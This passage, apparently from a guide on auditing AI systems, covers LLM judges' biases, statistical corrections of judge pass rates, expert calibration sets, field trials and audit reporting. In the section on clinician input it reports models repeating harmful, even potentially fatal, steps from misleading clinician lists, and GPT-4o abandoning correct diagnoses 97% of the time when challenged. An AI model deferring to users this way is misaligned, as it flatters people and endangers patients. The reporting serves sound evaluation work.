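The judge caught 91% of the harmful dialogues but correctly labelled only four of the nine harmless ones. A program that labelled every dialogue harmful would have agreed with this expert 90% of the time, more often than the judge did. The researchers conclude that the judge's ratings align well with expert judgement. That conclusion is reasonable for harmful dialogues, but the sample contains too few harmless ones to show that the judge can recognise them.

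### Known biases

Random errors tend to average out over thousands of outputs, but biases do not. LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, confident answers and, when comparing two, the answer in a particular position. Auditors can deal with position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Length bias is harder to handle, because a longer answer may be more complete.

Model judges can also favour their own output. In the study of real clinical questions, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and usefulness, which helps explain its negative correlation with the specialists. Epoch AI found the same preference in newer models. Using a judge from another developer removes the most obvious source of bias, but models from different companies may still miss the same problems.

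Some model judges are also too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four model judges with two independent clinicians on 50 items. GPT-5.5 passed 17 items that the stricter clinician had failed. Requiring all four judges to approve an item roughly halved these errors, but so did using the best judge alone.

When an auditor only wants to compare systems, a bias that favours one of them matters more than a bias that affects them all equally. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) illustrates this with simulated scores for a chatbot before and after its developer tells it to write more plainly. The new version is better by 1.5 points out of 25, but its answers are shorter and the judge gives longer answers higher scores, so the judge's scores show no difference. Yet a check on human-rated answers gives an intraclass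 correlation of 0.83, which would reassure most auditors.

Arawjo found the same problem in real data. Six judges scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed with those of trained raters at a kappa of 0.66. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002), while the raters' scores did not (*p* = 0.47). The judges scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low. With hundreds of essays, even a small bias looks like a real effect.

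### Checking the judge is a predictive audit

A language model judge that marks replies "pass" or "fail" is a classifier, so auditors can check it the way they would check a model that predicts sepsis. Each reply is a case, the judge's verdict is the prediction and the expert's verdict is the reference label. The replies that both have rated form the calibration set. The test also needs held-out data. Arawjo warns that even reading a few disagreements and adjusting the judge's prompt counts as training on them, so the auditor then needs a fresh set.

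Suppose pharmacists rate 200 randomly chosen replies from the painkiller chatbot, and an LLM judge rates the same ones.

| | Pharmacists: pass | Pharmacists: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 126 | 18 | 144 |
| Judge: fail | 14 | 42 | 56 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Raw agreement is 84% and kappa is 0.61. Sensitivity, the share of good replies that the judge passes, is 126/140, or 0.9. Specificity, the share of bad replies that it fails, is 42/60, or 0.7, so the judge passes 30% of the replies that pharmacists consider unacceptable. Yet its overall pass rate of 72% is close to the pharmacists' 70%, because the 14 replies it wrongly fails offset most of the 18 it wrongly passes.

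### Two ways to correct a pass rate

Suppose the judge rates 2,000 new replies that no pharmacist has read. The auditor knows the judge's pass rate, *p*, and wants to know the pass rate pharmacists would have given, *θ*.

The first method starts from how the judge's passes arise. It passes a share *q*₁ (the sensitivity) of the good replies, and wrongly passes a share 1 − *q*₀ of the bad ones, where *q*₀ is the specificity. So

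*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*).

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The formula works only if the judge does better than chance (*q*₀ + *q*₁ > 1).

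The second method, prediction-powered inference, skips the error rates and measures how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the experts' on the calibration set:

*θ* = *p* − (judge's pass rate on the calibration set − experts' pass rate on the calibration set).

In the example, the excess is 0.72 − 0.70 = 0.02.

| Judge's pass rate on new replies | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|
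| 72% | (0.72 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 70% | 0.72 − 0.02 = 70% |
| 80% | (0.80 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 83.3% | 0.80 − 0.02 = 78% |

The results in the second row differ because the methods make different assumptions about the new replies. Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge still passes 90% of good replies and 30% of bad ones, but allows the share of good replies to change. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average excess is still 2 points. The latter assumption holds, apart from sampling error, when the calibration set is a random sample of the same kind of replies.

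If the judge's error rates stay the same, the excess changes as the chatbot improves, because there are fewer bad replies to pass by mistake and more good ones to fail by mistake. The excess is 0.3(1 − *θ*) − 0.1*θ*, which is 2 points when 70% of replies are good and −3.3 points when 83.3% are. So if the chatbot has improved and the judge hasn't changed, 83.3% is the right estimate.

But the judge's error rates may have changed too. If the chatbot's new version writes longer replies and the judge favours them, the judge could pass 80% of replies when pharmacists would still pass only 70%, and both corrections would be wrong. The jump from 72% to 80% is a reason to suspect a change, since two random samples of these sizes from the same population would differ by that much less than one time in 50, but only new ratings from pharmacists can show what has changed.

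### How precise the corrected rate is

With 2,000 verdicts, the margin of error on the judge's raw pass rate is only about 2 points. More verdicts would shrink that margin, but the rate would still estimate what the judge passes, not what pharmacists would pass. Correcting the rate adds uncertainty from the calibration set. The table gives approximate 95% margins for the example when the judge's pass rate is 72%, using formulas from Lee, Zeng and colleagues and from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

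| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists' 200 ratings, no judge | 70% | ±6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 70% | ±8.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | ±5.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 70% | ±5.2 points |

In this example, Rogan–Gladen gives a less precise result than the experts' ratings alone. It divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, here 0.6, which magnifies every error in the inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the calibration set is a random sample of the outputs under study. The tuned version gives the judge's verdicts less weight the less closely they track the experts' ratings, so in large samples it should do at least as well as those ratings alone.

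Arawjo describes the benefit of the tuned version as an effective number of expert ratings:

effective ratings = *m* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *m*/*N*)),

where *m* is the number of expert ratings, *N* is the total number of outputs and *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Here *ρ*² is 0.375 and *N* is 2,200, so the 200 ratings are worth about 303. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would make them worth about 690. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if *ρ*² is at least 0.4, and abandoning it below 0.2.

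Rogan–Gladen needs a more accurate judge to improve on the experts' ratings alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 when half the outputs are good and about 0.96 when 95% are good, according to Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula. They tested seven judges on a large set of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

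### How many expert ratings are enough

Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert ratings for each system or condition, and the accompanying software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15. These minimums come partly from simulations of when the statistics become unreliable. Meeting them does not guarantee a useful answer, because even a tuned estimate in the painkiller example would have a margin of about 13 points with 30 ratings.

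The number of replies experts must rate depends on the precision the auditor wants. For a margin of 5 points in the example, the pharmacists would have to rate about 320 replies without a judge and about 540 with the Rogan–Gladen correction, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a lower figure, about 200 for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected pass rate in their example is close to zero.

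A small set of expert ratings can still settle a practical question. Divekar used 100 expert ratings, which took two hours, to correct 8,400 verdicts from a model judge and rank three versions of a search system. A live test on customers confirmed the ranking, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. The uncorrected verdicts overrated all three versions and could not distinguish between them. This is a favourable case, because judging whether a product matches a search is much easier than judging medical advice.

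A random sample of replies is a poor calibration set for rare failures. If 1% of replies are dangerous, a sample of 200 contains about two, too few to show how often the judge recognises a dangerous reply. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) used 30 clinician assessments to justify using a model as the judge in a larger comparison of systems that write case reports. On one measure, the clinicians and the judge gave every report the same rating, so kappa was undefined. This agreement does not show whether the judge would notice a bad report.

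Auditors can add dangerous replies to the sample to measure how often the judge catches them. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the added replies are typical of the dangerous ones that occur in use. With prediction-powered inference, auditors would need to weight the replies to restore the original proportions of safe and dangerous ones.

When expert ratings are scarce, auditors can also assume that the judge's error rates fall within a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) calculates this range from the expert ratings. The method introduces a small bias but makes the estimate steadier, and it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Applying it separately to outputs on which the judge was more and less confident reduced the error by up to about 30%, which suggests that a single pair of error rates is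 often too simple.

### When the system or the judge changes

Measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every system can produce badly wrong comparisons. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. According to the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma was 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

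The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where a total of 1 is no better than chance. Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate calibration data for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times too large. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and weakening the conclusion when they are high or differ between models.

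What the auditor has to redo depends on what has changed.

| Change | New work needed |
|---|---|
| New judge, or new instructions for it | Run the judge again on the stored outputs; the experts' ratings remain valid |
| New version of the chatbot | Experts rate a sample of its outputs |
| New kinds of users or questions | Experts rate a sample from the new use |
| Revised rubric | Experts and judge both rate the stored outputs again |

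The saving in the first row matters because companies update their models often. But if the auditor uses the stored ratings to improve the new judge's instructions, the auditor can no longer use them to test that judge.

### What no correction repairs

Both corrections treat the experts' verdicts as correct. If experts disagree, the corrected rate depends on whose verdicts the auditor used. In the study of missing information, agreement between the two independent clinicians had a kappa of only 0.47. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the field, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. An auditor could report either figure as the judge's accuracy, and the first would make the judge look much more reliable.

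A faulty rubric is harder to notice. If it has no criterion for kidney disease, the pharmacists and the judge may both pass a reply that recommends ibuprofen to someone whose kidneys are failing. The calibration set would then show perfect agreement, and the correction would be zero.

Correcting the average also doesn't correct the individual verdicts. If the judge passes 1,440 of 2,000 replies, about 180 of those passes are wrong at the error rates in the example. The auditor can subtract them from the total but can't tell which replies they are. This may be acceptable for choosing between two chatbots, but not if the hospital plans to use the judge to decide which replies reach patients.

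### Should judges replace experts?

The best argument for replacing experts with a language model is that experts can often review only a small number of replies. A panel that reads 200 replies may never see a question about warfarin, while a model judge can check every reply to such questions and repeat the check after each update. Experts are also inconsistent, and their reference answers are sometimes wrong. On narrow, explicit criteria, the best model judges already agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

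The argument against using a model as the judge is that auditors hire experts mainly for knowledge that nobody has written down. The dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study noticed dangers that GPT-4 did not mention, and newer model judges still passed medical answers that a clinician rejected. A model judge may also have the same gaps in knowledge as the chatbot it is rating, in which case it will err most often where the chatbot does. Auditors would still need experts to measure those errors.

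The second argument is stronger for safety audits, where unexpected failures matter most. The first is strong for repeated checks of criteria that experts have already written and tested. An auditor who uses a language model for these checks still needs experts for the calibration set and for reading outputs without a checklist.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest another division of labour, in which language-model judges eliminate the worst of many models and experts compare the rest. In the later results on real clinical questions, however, the language-model judges usually identified the specialists' favourite but ranked the other systems differently. An auditor who used such judges to draw up a shortlist could therefore discard the system that specialists would have placed second.

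## Do experts' ratings of outputs predict what happens in use?

A rating of a chatbot's reply covers only the text, whether the rater is a pharmacist or a language model. An auditor may want to assess three separate things. The output is what the system produces, such as a reply about painkillers. The decision is what a person does with the output, such as which tablets they take. The result is what happens afterwards, such as whether they bleed.

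An output that experts rate highly may not lead to a better decision or outcome. The person with the sore knee may never mention warfarin, so the chatbot gives a good answer to an incomplete question. They may take ibuprofen despite the warning, or they may already have known to avoid it, in which case the warning doesn't affect their decision. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin doesn't always cause a bleed, so outcomes can look the same after good and bad advice.

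### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between a model's output and its user's decision, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of them used a search engine or a trusted health website.

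The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

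Information was lost in both directions between people and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the person's first message left out something the chatbot needed, and only seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. Across all conversations, the chatbots brought up a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. Fewer than 34.5% of final answers named one, so at most about half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition named it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them relevant, and people were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

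The scoring probably exaggerates the gap on conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and people listed only 1.3 conditions on average. The question about the level of care allowed only one answer, and there the gap was much smaller and, for Llama 3, could have been due to chance.

Tests without real users did not predict how well people would do when using the models. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which people using them scored below 20%. The simulated patients' scores were only weakly related to real people's scores on choosing the level of care, and unrelated on identifying conditions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) concludes more broadly from such findings that tests built on ready-made cases skip the stage at which a patient puts a vague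 worry into words, so a high score is no evidence that a model can help a patient do this.

The models in Bean and colleagues' study date from 2024, and newer ones may produce better questions. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and describe them worse.

### What the user writes changes the output

Doctors also leave things out, and they add their own opinions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a doctor's opinion affects a model's advice. They ran 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 21 configurations of eight models, 20 times each. Each time, the model received either the case alone, the case with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, or the case with a misleading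 version of that list. The misleading version omitted the correct diagnosis and recommended steps an inexperienced doctor might take. The researchers instructed the model to do its own analysis and not to copy the clinician.

With the expert's list, models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain is copying, because the correct diagnosis was on the list. With the misleading list, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, ranging from a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o to no loss for one version of Gemini 3 Pro.

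The models also repeated harmful steps from the misleading lists. Clinicians had rated the worst harm each of the 246 steps could cause.

| Worst harm the step could cause | Steps repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Steps repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

Keeping only the steps that appear in most runs would remove many of the harmful ones, but it would also lose some good advice, since the filter kept 73% of the expert's helpful steps. Adding a sentence in which the clinician admits being unsure also helped, though it did little to stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

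A model that ignored its user would be less easily misled by bad input but harder to correct. When the researchers argued against a model's diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned incorrect diagnoses every time and correct ones 97% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 abandoned correct diagnoses only about 6% to 7% of the time but kept incorrect ones in nearly three-quarters of cases.

An expert who rates a model's answers to neatly written cases is therefore rating different outputs from those a hurried doctor with a mistaken hunch would get. Lopez and colleagues wrote the misleading input themselves and did not measure what doctors did with the answers, so the study can't show how often a doctor's wrong opinion steers a model's answers in a clinic. Auditors can still borrow the method by adding a plausible wrong opinion to some test prompts.

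### The unemployment office

An audit can also go wrong by comparing the system with the wrong thing. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment claims, in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, the adjudicator sends one or both of them questions. The tool suggested topics to ask about and drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit. The Stanford researchers built it with the state's labour department by training small Llama 3 models on past claims.

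Eight adjudicators worked through 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs. They handled about ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. The researchers randomised which came first. They assigned four adjudicators to each claim, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. Six members of the department's quality assurance team then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the questions the department had originally sent, or the model's unedited draft.

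The adjudicators liked the tool. All eight called it useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But it saved an average of four seconds per claim, a difference easily due to chance (*p* = 0.8). Adjudicators asked slightly more questions with it (4.3 against 3.8). The quality ratings depended on the comparison:

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Pairs | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
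| Model alone against the questions originally sent | 54% | 31% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Adjudicators without the tool against the questions originally sent | 56% | 26% | 105 | 0.001 |
| Adjudicators with the tool against adjudicators without it | No clear difference | No clear difference | 750 | 0.37 |

The second row shows that adjudicators in the trial improved on the old questions by at least as much without the tool as with it. A department that saw only the first row and the adjudicators' praise might well have adopted the tool to improve its questions. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the eight adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, may have benefited from having no backlog and a more convenient display of each claim, or may have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial.

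The historical comparison mixes all of these effects with the tool's effect. The control group removes them, because the same people worked under the same conditions with and without the tool. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the tool did little for these adjudicators in a calm setting. The researchers expect it to help more when an office is overloaded and hiring beginners, which is plausible but untested. Their best evidence is that the quality team strongly preferred the AI-assisted drafts of two adjudicators who said the tool often showed them new topics, but two people are too few to settle the question.

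The trial also ended at the decision about what to ask, so it did not measure whether better questions would have led to fewer wrong denials or fewer appeals.

### Better decisions, similar results

AI can improve decisions, as it did for the physicians in Wu and colleagues' randomised study. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw a model's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Because they all first answered without the model, some of the gain could have come from reconsidering the question.

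Physicians were more likely to give up their own answer when they thought a source supported the model's, whether or not the model was right. When the model was right and the physician wrong, physicians switched to the model's answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When the model was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, but they suggest a problem with rating outputs alone. A rater may count a convincing citation as a strength, while in use it also makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer.

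In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial in Kenya that measured all three objects. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without a GPT-4o tool built into the patient record. The tool read what the officer typed and raised an alert if something looked wrong. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics.

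| Object | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts | 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate |
| Decision | Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 visits | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high with the tool |
| Result | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without; no significant difference |

Officers did not act on some of the good advice. They followed the serious alerts fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Better decisions also could not have improved outcomes much, since about 98% of patients in the control group had no treatment failure. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool's effect lay between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so it could still have a modest benefit. The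 clinics also belonged to one private network that already audited its care, so the tool might help more elsewhere.

### An accurate score that led to more admissions

Even when auditors can check a predictive model's scores against what later happened, they are only measuring the accuracy of its output. The Michigan validation of Epic's sepsis model, for example, measured how many cases the alerts missed, but not whether nurses gave better care because of them.

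PRISM, a Welsh risk score much like SPARRA, predicts who will need emergency hospital admission within a year. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that introduced PRISM to 32 general practices in random order and followed 230,099 patients. The score's AUC was 0.749, comparable to similar tools, although it underestimated the risk of the patients most likely to be admitted. The practices were supposed to use it to keep people out of hospital, but emergency admissions rose by 1%, visits to emergency departments rose by 3%, and health care cost £76 more per patient per year. Deaths did not change. Patients surveyed reported somewhat better physical health but were slightly less satisfied with their care.

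The researchers suspect that the scores, together with payments for managing high-risk patients, made doctors more aware of unmet needs and more willing to send people to hospital. Doctors had no proven way to prevent the admissions that PRISM predicted. The training suggested home visits and case reviews but left the choice to each practice, and a plan to give practices more access to community teams did not go ahead.

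Schools in Wisconsin had a similar problem with a score that predicted which pupils would fail to graduate on time. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. Comparing the predictions with graduation records could not show whether the scores had helped anyone. The comparison could even mislead, because if a school helped a high-risk pupil graduate on time, the prediction would look wrong.

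### When a field trial is worth its cost

A field trial tests a system in real work against a comparison group. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, says evaluations should be proportionate to what is at stake. The guidance leaves the tool's accuracy to other guidance and recommends randomised trials for new AI products, according to Global Government Forum's *New guidance issued to help UK government departments evaluate AI's impact*.

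The cost depends heavily on which object the trial measures. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The rates for treatment failure and for hospitalisation or death below are close to those in the Kenyan trial.

| What the trial counts | Without AI | With AI | People per group |
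|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 70% | 80% | 290 |
| Treatment failures | 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Hospitalisations or deaths | 0.4% | 0.3% | 55,000 |

If the trial randomises clinicians instead of patients, it needs even more patients, because those who share a clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial.

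Expert review is enough to reject a system. If pharmacists find that a chatbot often recommends ibuprofen to people on warfarin, its developers can fix it without running a trial first. Review can also be enough to approve a system when people will use the output almost unchanged and experts can see everything that matters in it, as when they check a catalogue description against the photograph and its records. It can also be enough for a minor update to a system that has done well in a trial, if people still use the system in the same way.

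A trial is worth running when the main argument for a system is a claim about people, such as that it saves staff time or prevents admissions, and when a wrong answer would affect many people or be hard to reverse. An experiment on old cases or invented scenarios is often a sensible first step, because it can measure decisions without putting anyone at risk. If that goes well, introducing the system gradually in random order, as in Wales, lets an organisation run a trial while it adopts the system.

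Auditors can sometimes measure an earlier step instead of the final outcome, if the link between the two is already known. Doctors know that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding, so a trial of the painkiller chatbot could count how many people on warfarin choose ibuprofen after using it, instead of waiting for enough cases of bleeding. That trial would take hundreds of participants. For the unemployment tool, auditors can't rely on the quality of its questions until someone shows that better questions lead to more accurate decisions about benefits.

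## What must an audit report contain before others can act on it?

A hospital deciding whether to offer the painkiller chatbot to patients may have only an audit report to rely on. Suppose the auditors report that 92% of 300 replies were safe. If they drew 300 questions at random from real use and collected one reply to each, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. If they drew 60 questions and collected five replies to each, it is about 5 points, assuming that half of the variation in scores comes from differences between questions. If a pharmacist wrote the questions to provoke failures, the 92% doesn't measure how safe the chatbot is in ordinary use. The hospital can't tell which of these happened unless the report states how the auditors chose the questions and how many replies they collected to each one.

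### A short record and a long one

A report on a fixed scoring model can be fairly short. Readers mainly need the version, the threshold, the source of the test records, the definition of the outcome, and the counts of correct and incorrect flags for each group. They can work out the error rates from the counts. If sensitivity and specificity are likely to be similar at their own hospital, they can also estimate how many flags would be correct there. Anyone with the model and the records can rerun the test and get the same scores.

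A report on a chatbot needs more detail on almost every point.

| What the reader needs to know | Fixed scoring model | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditors tested | Version and threshold | Model version, service that ran it, settings, hidden instructions, and any documents it could search |
| Inputs | Source and dates of the records, and who was left out | The prompts, who chose them and how |
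| Repeats | None needed | Outputs per prompt, and whether one bad output counts as a failure |
| Standard | Definition of the outcome | The full rubric, and the rule for combining its criteria |
| Judges | Who or what supplied the labels | Raters' qualifications, training and interests, and the error rates of any LLM judge |
| Agreement | Checked on a sample of labels | Reported for each criterion, before discussion |
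| When the result lapses | New version, new kind of patient or new record-keeping | The same, plus changes to the instructions, documents, settings or service |

Auditors should also keep the outputs and the ratings. A developer may withdraw a model within months, after which nobody can collect new replies, but a second pharmacist could still read the saved replies and disagree with the first one's ratings. Publishing everything, however, may identify patients in real conversations, and a developer could train the next version on the published prompts, which would raise its score without making it safer in general. One compromise is to publish a sample and let other auditors inspect the rest in confidence.

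### Six kinds of context

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist of six kinds of context to make audit reports easier to interpret. They also propose that auditors justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their methods. The researchers reviewed 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside organisations. For each item on the checklist, they gave a report 0 if it omitted the item, 1 for minimal coverage and 2 for full coverage.

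| Kind of context | What the report should state | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | Version, purpose, parts left out, and when the result expires | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | Method, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What the auditors could see, and their time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
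| Integrity | How the auditors were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, and how to send corrections | 1.10 |

The reports were weakest on the facts a reader needs to judge the auditors' independence. Only three of the 20 gave any information about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and most of it was about people hired to provide a human comparison, not the auditors. Twelve reports described the auditors' expertise, seven described their access or resources, and only three described their background. Reporting varied even within one company, and the average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

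These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the evaluation. A company could get full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed its report and explaining why, while a careful evaluation with a brief report could score badly. The reports are at least a year and a half old, so companies may disclose more now.

None of the 20 reports stated what would make its findings obsolete. Staufer and colleagues suggest naming the changes that would do so, such as further training, a new component or a new use. An auditor of the painkiller chatbot might write that the result no longer holds if the developer changes the model or its drug database, or if the hospital offers it to children. To catch changes the developer doesn't announce, the hospital could rerun a small set of stored prompts every week and call the pharmacists back if the replies change more than usual.

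Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, note that evidence can also go out of date because the data or working conditions have changed since the test. This applies to fixed scoring models too, but their owners decide when to replace them, while a hospital that rents access to a language model may not be able to choose when it is replaced.

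The Audit Cards checklist is incomplete for audits that rely on expert judgement. It covers the auditors' expertise but not how many outputs they collected per prompt or how far raters agreed. Auditors would have to add such details, which the checklist leaves to guides on particular methods. Longer reports also take time that small organisations may not have, and readers can't easily verify what the auditors disclose. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on evaluation, and some said that policymakers read reports only at a high level. A report therefore needs a short, plain-language summary of the main result and its limits, followed by the details.

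### Why findings often change nothing

Even a complete report may not help anyone fix the system. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews held in early 2025 with 19 practitioners who worked on language-model products in fields such as health care, law and education. Seventeen of them had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

Some findings were too general to act on. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising, which the developers had not noticed. They accepted the criticism but did not know whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona, the length of its replies or the flow of the conversation.

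Other findings were specific but had many possible causes. A reply can depend on the model, its instructions, its temperature and the documents that a search step retrieves. One practitioner said they had to build a separate set of tests to find which combination of parts had caused a problem. With earlier machine-learning models, companies often had a routine response to a bad result, such as retraining the model on newer data after an alert that incoming data had changed.

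Sometimes nobody had decided what a bad result would mean. One practitioner asked what the team would do if its product scored 0.5 for "groundedness", which is how well the supplied documents support its answers. The best answer was that the team would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another practitioner said that when teams found problems late in development, they released the product anyway and postponed the fixes.

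van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the response before testing. For each part of a system, a team would write down how it is most likely to fail, how they would notice, and what they could change. Domain experts would explain why an output is wrong instead of only marking it wrong, and developers would change one thing at a time and record the effect. These ideas come partly from teams that had found them useful, but the researchers did not test whether they lead to more repairs. They also relied on what practitioners said about their own work, and recruited them through professional networks, so teams that had given up on evaluation may be missing.

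For example, suppose the chatbot recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, and the pharmacist notes that the reply never mentions bleeding. The auditor finds nothing about warfarin in the documents the chatbot retrieved, then adds the right page and asks the question 20 more times. If the warning now appears every time, the fault is probably in the search step, and the developer can start there. The report should include the whole conversation, which the practitioners who reviewed AI-assisted audits of a shopping assistant also wanted. It should also state a consequence agreed before the test, such as that the hospital will not offer the chatbot to people on warfarin if more than 1% of replies to them recommend ibuprofen.

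The researchers also defend the informal "vibe checks" that 12 of the practitioners used, in which people try a system and note what feels wrong. They see these checks as a necessary adaptation to language models, not a stopgap until better metrics exist. Their argument is convincing for a team deciding what to fix next, but an audit still needs stated criteria.

An older study found similar neglect of what happens after testing. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 audit practitioners and catalogued 390 auditing tools, with data up to September 2023. More than 180 of the tools helped auditors set or manage standards, and more than 100 measured performance. Only two helped them communicate results, both by displaying data. The catalogue covers mostly English-language tools from Western organisations, and many newer tools have appeared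 since. Missing software was only part of the problem, since the auditors named lack of funding as a major reason why results had little effect.

### How often experts take part

Experts can explain failures only if companies ask them to. For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Most survey questions were about one specific system the respondent had worked on. Typical users were involved in 58% of cases and outside domain experts in 23%.

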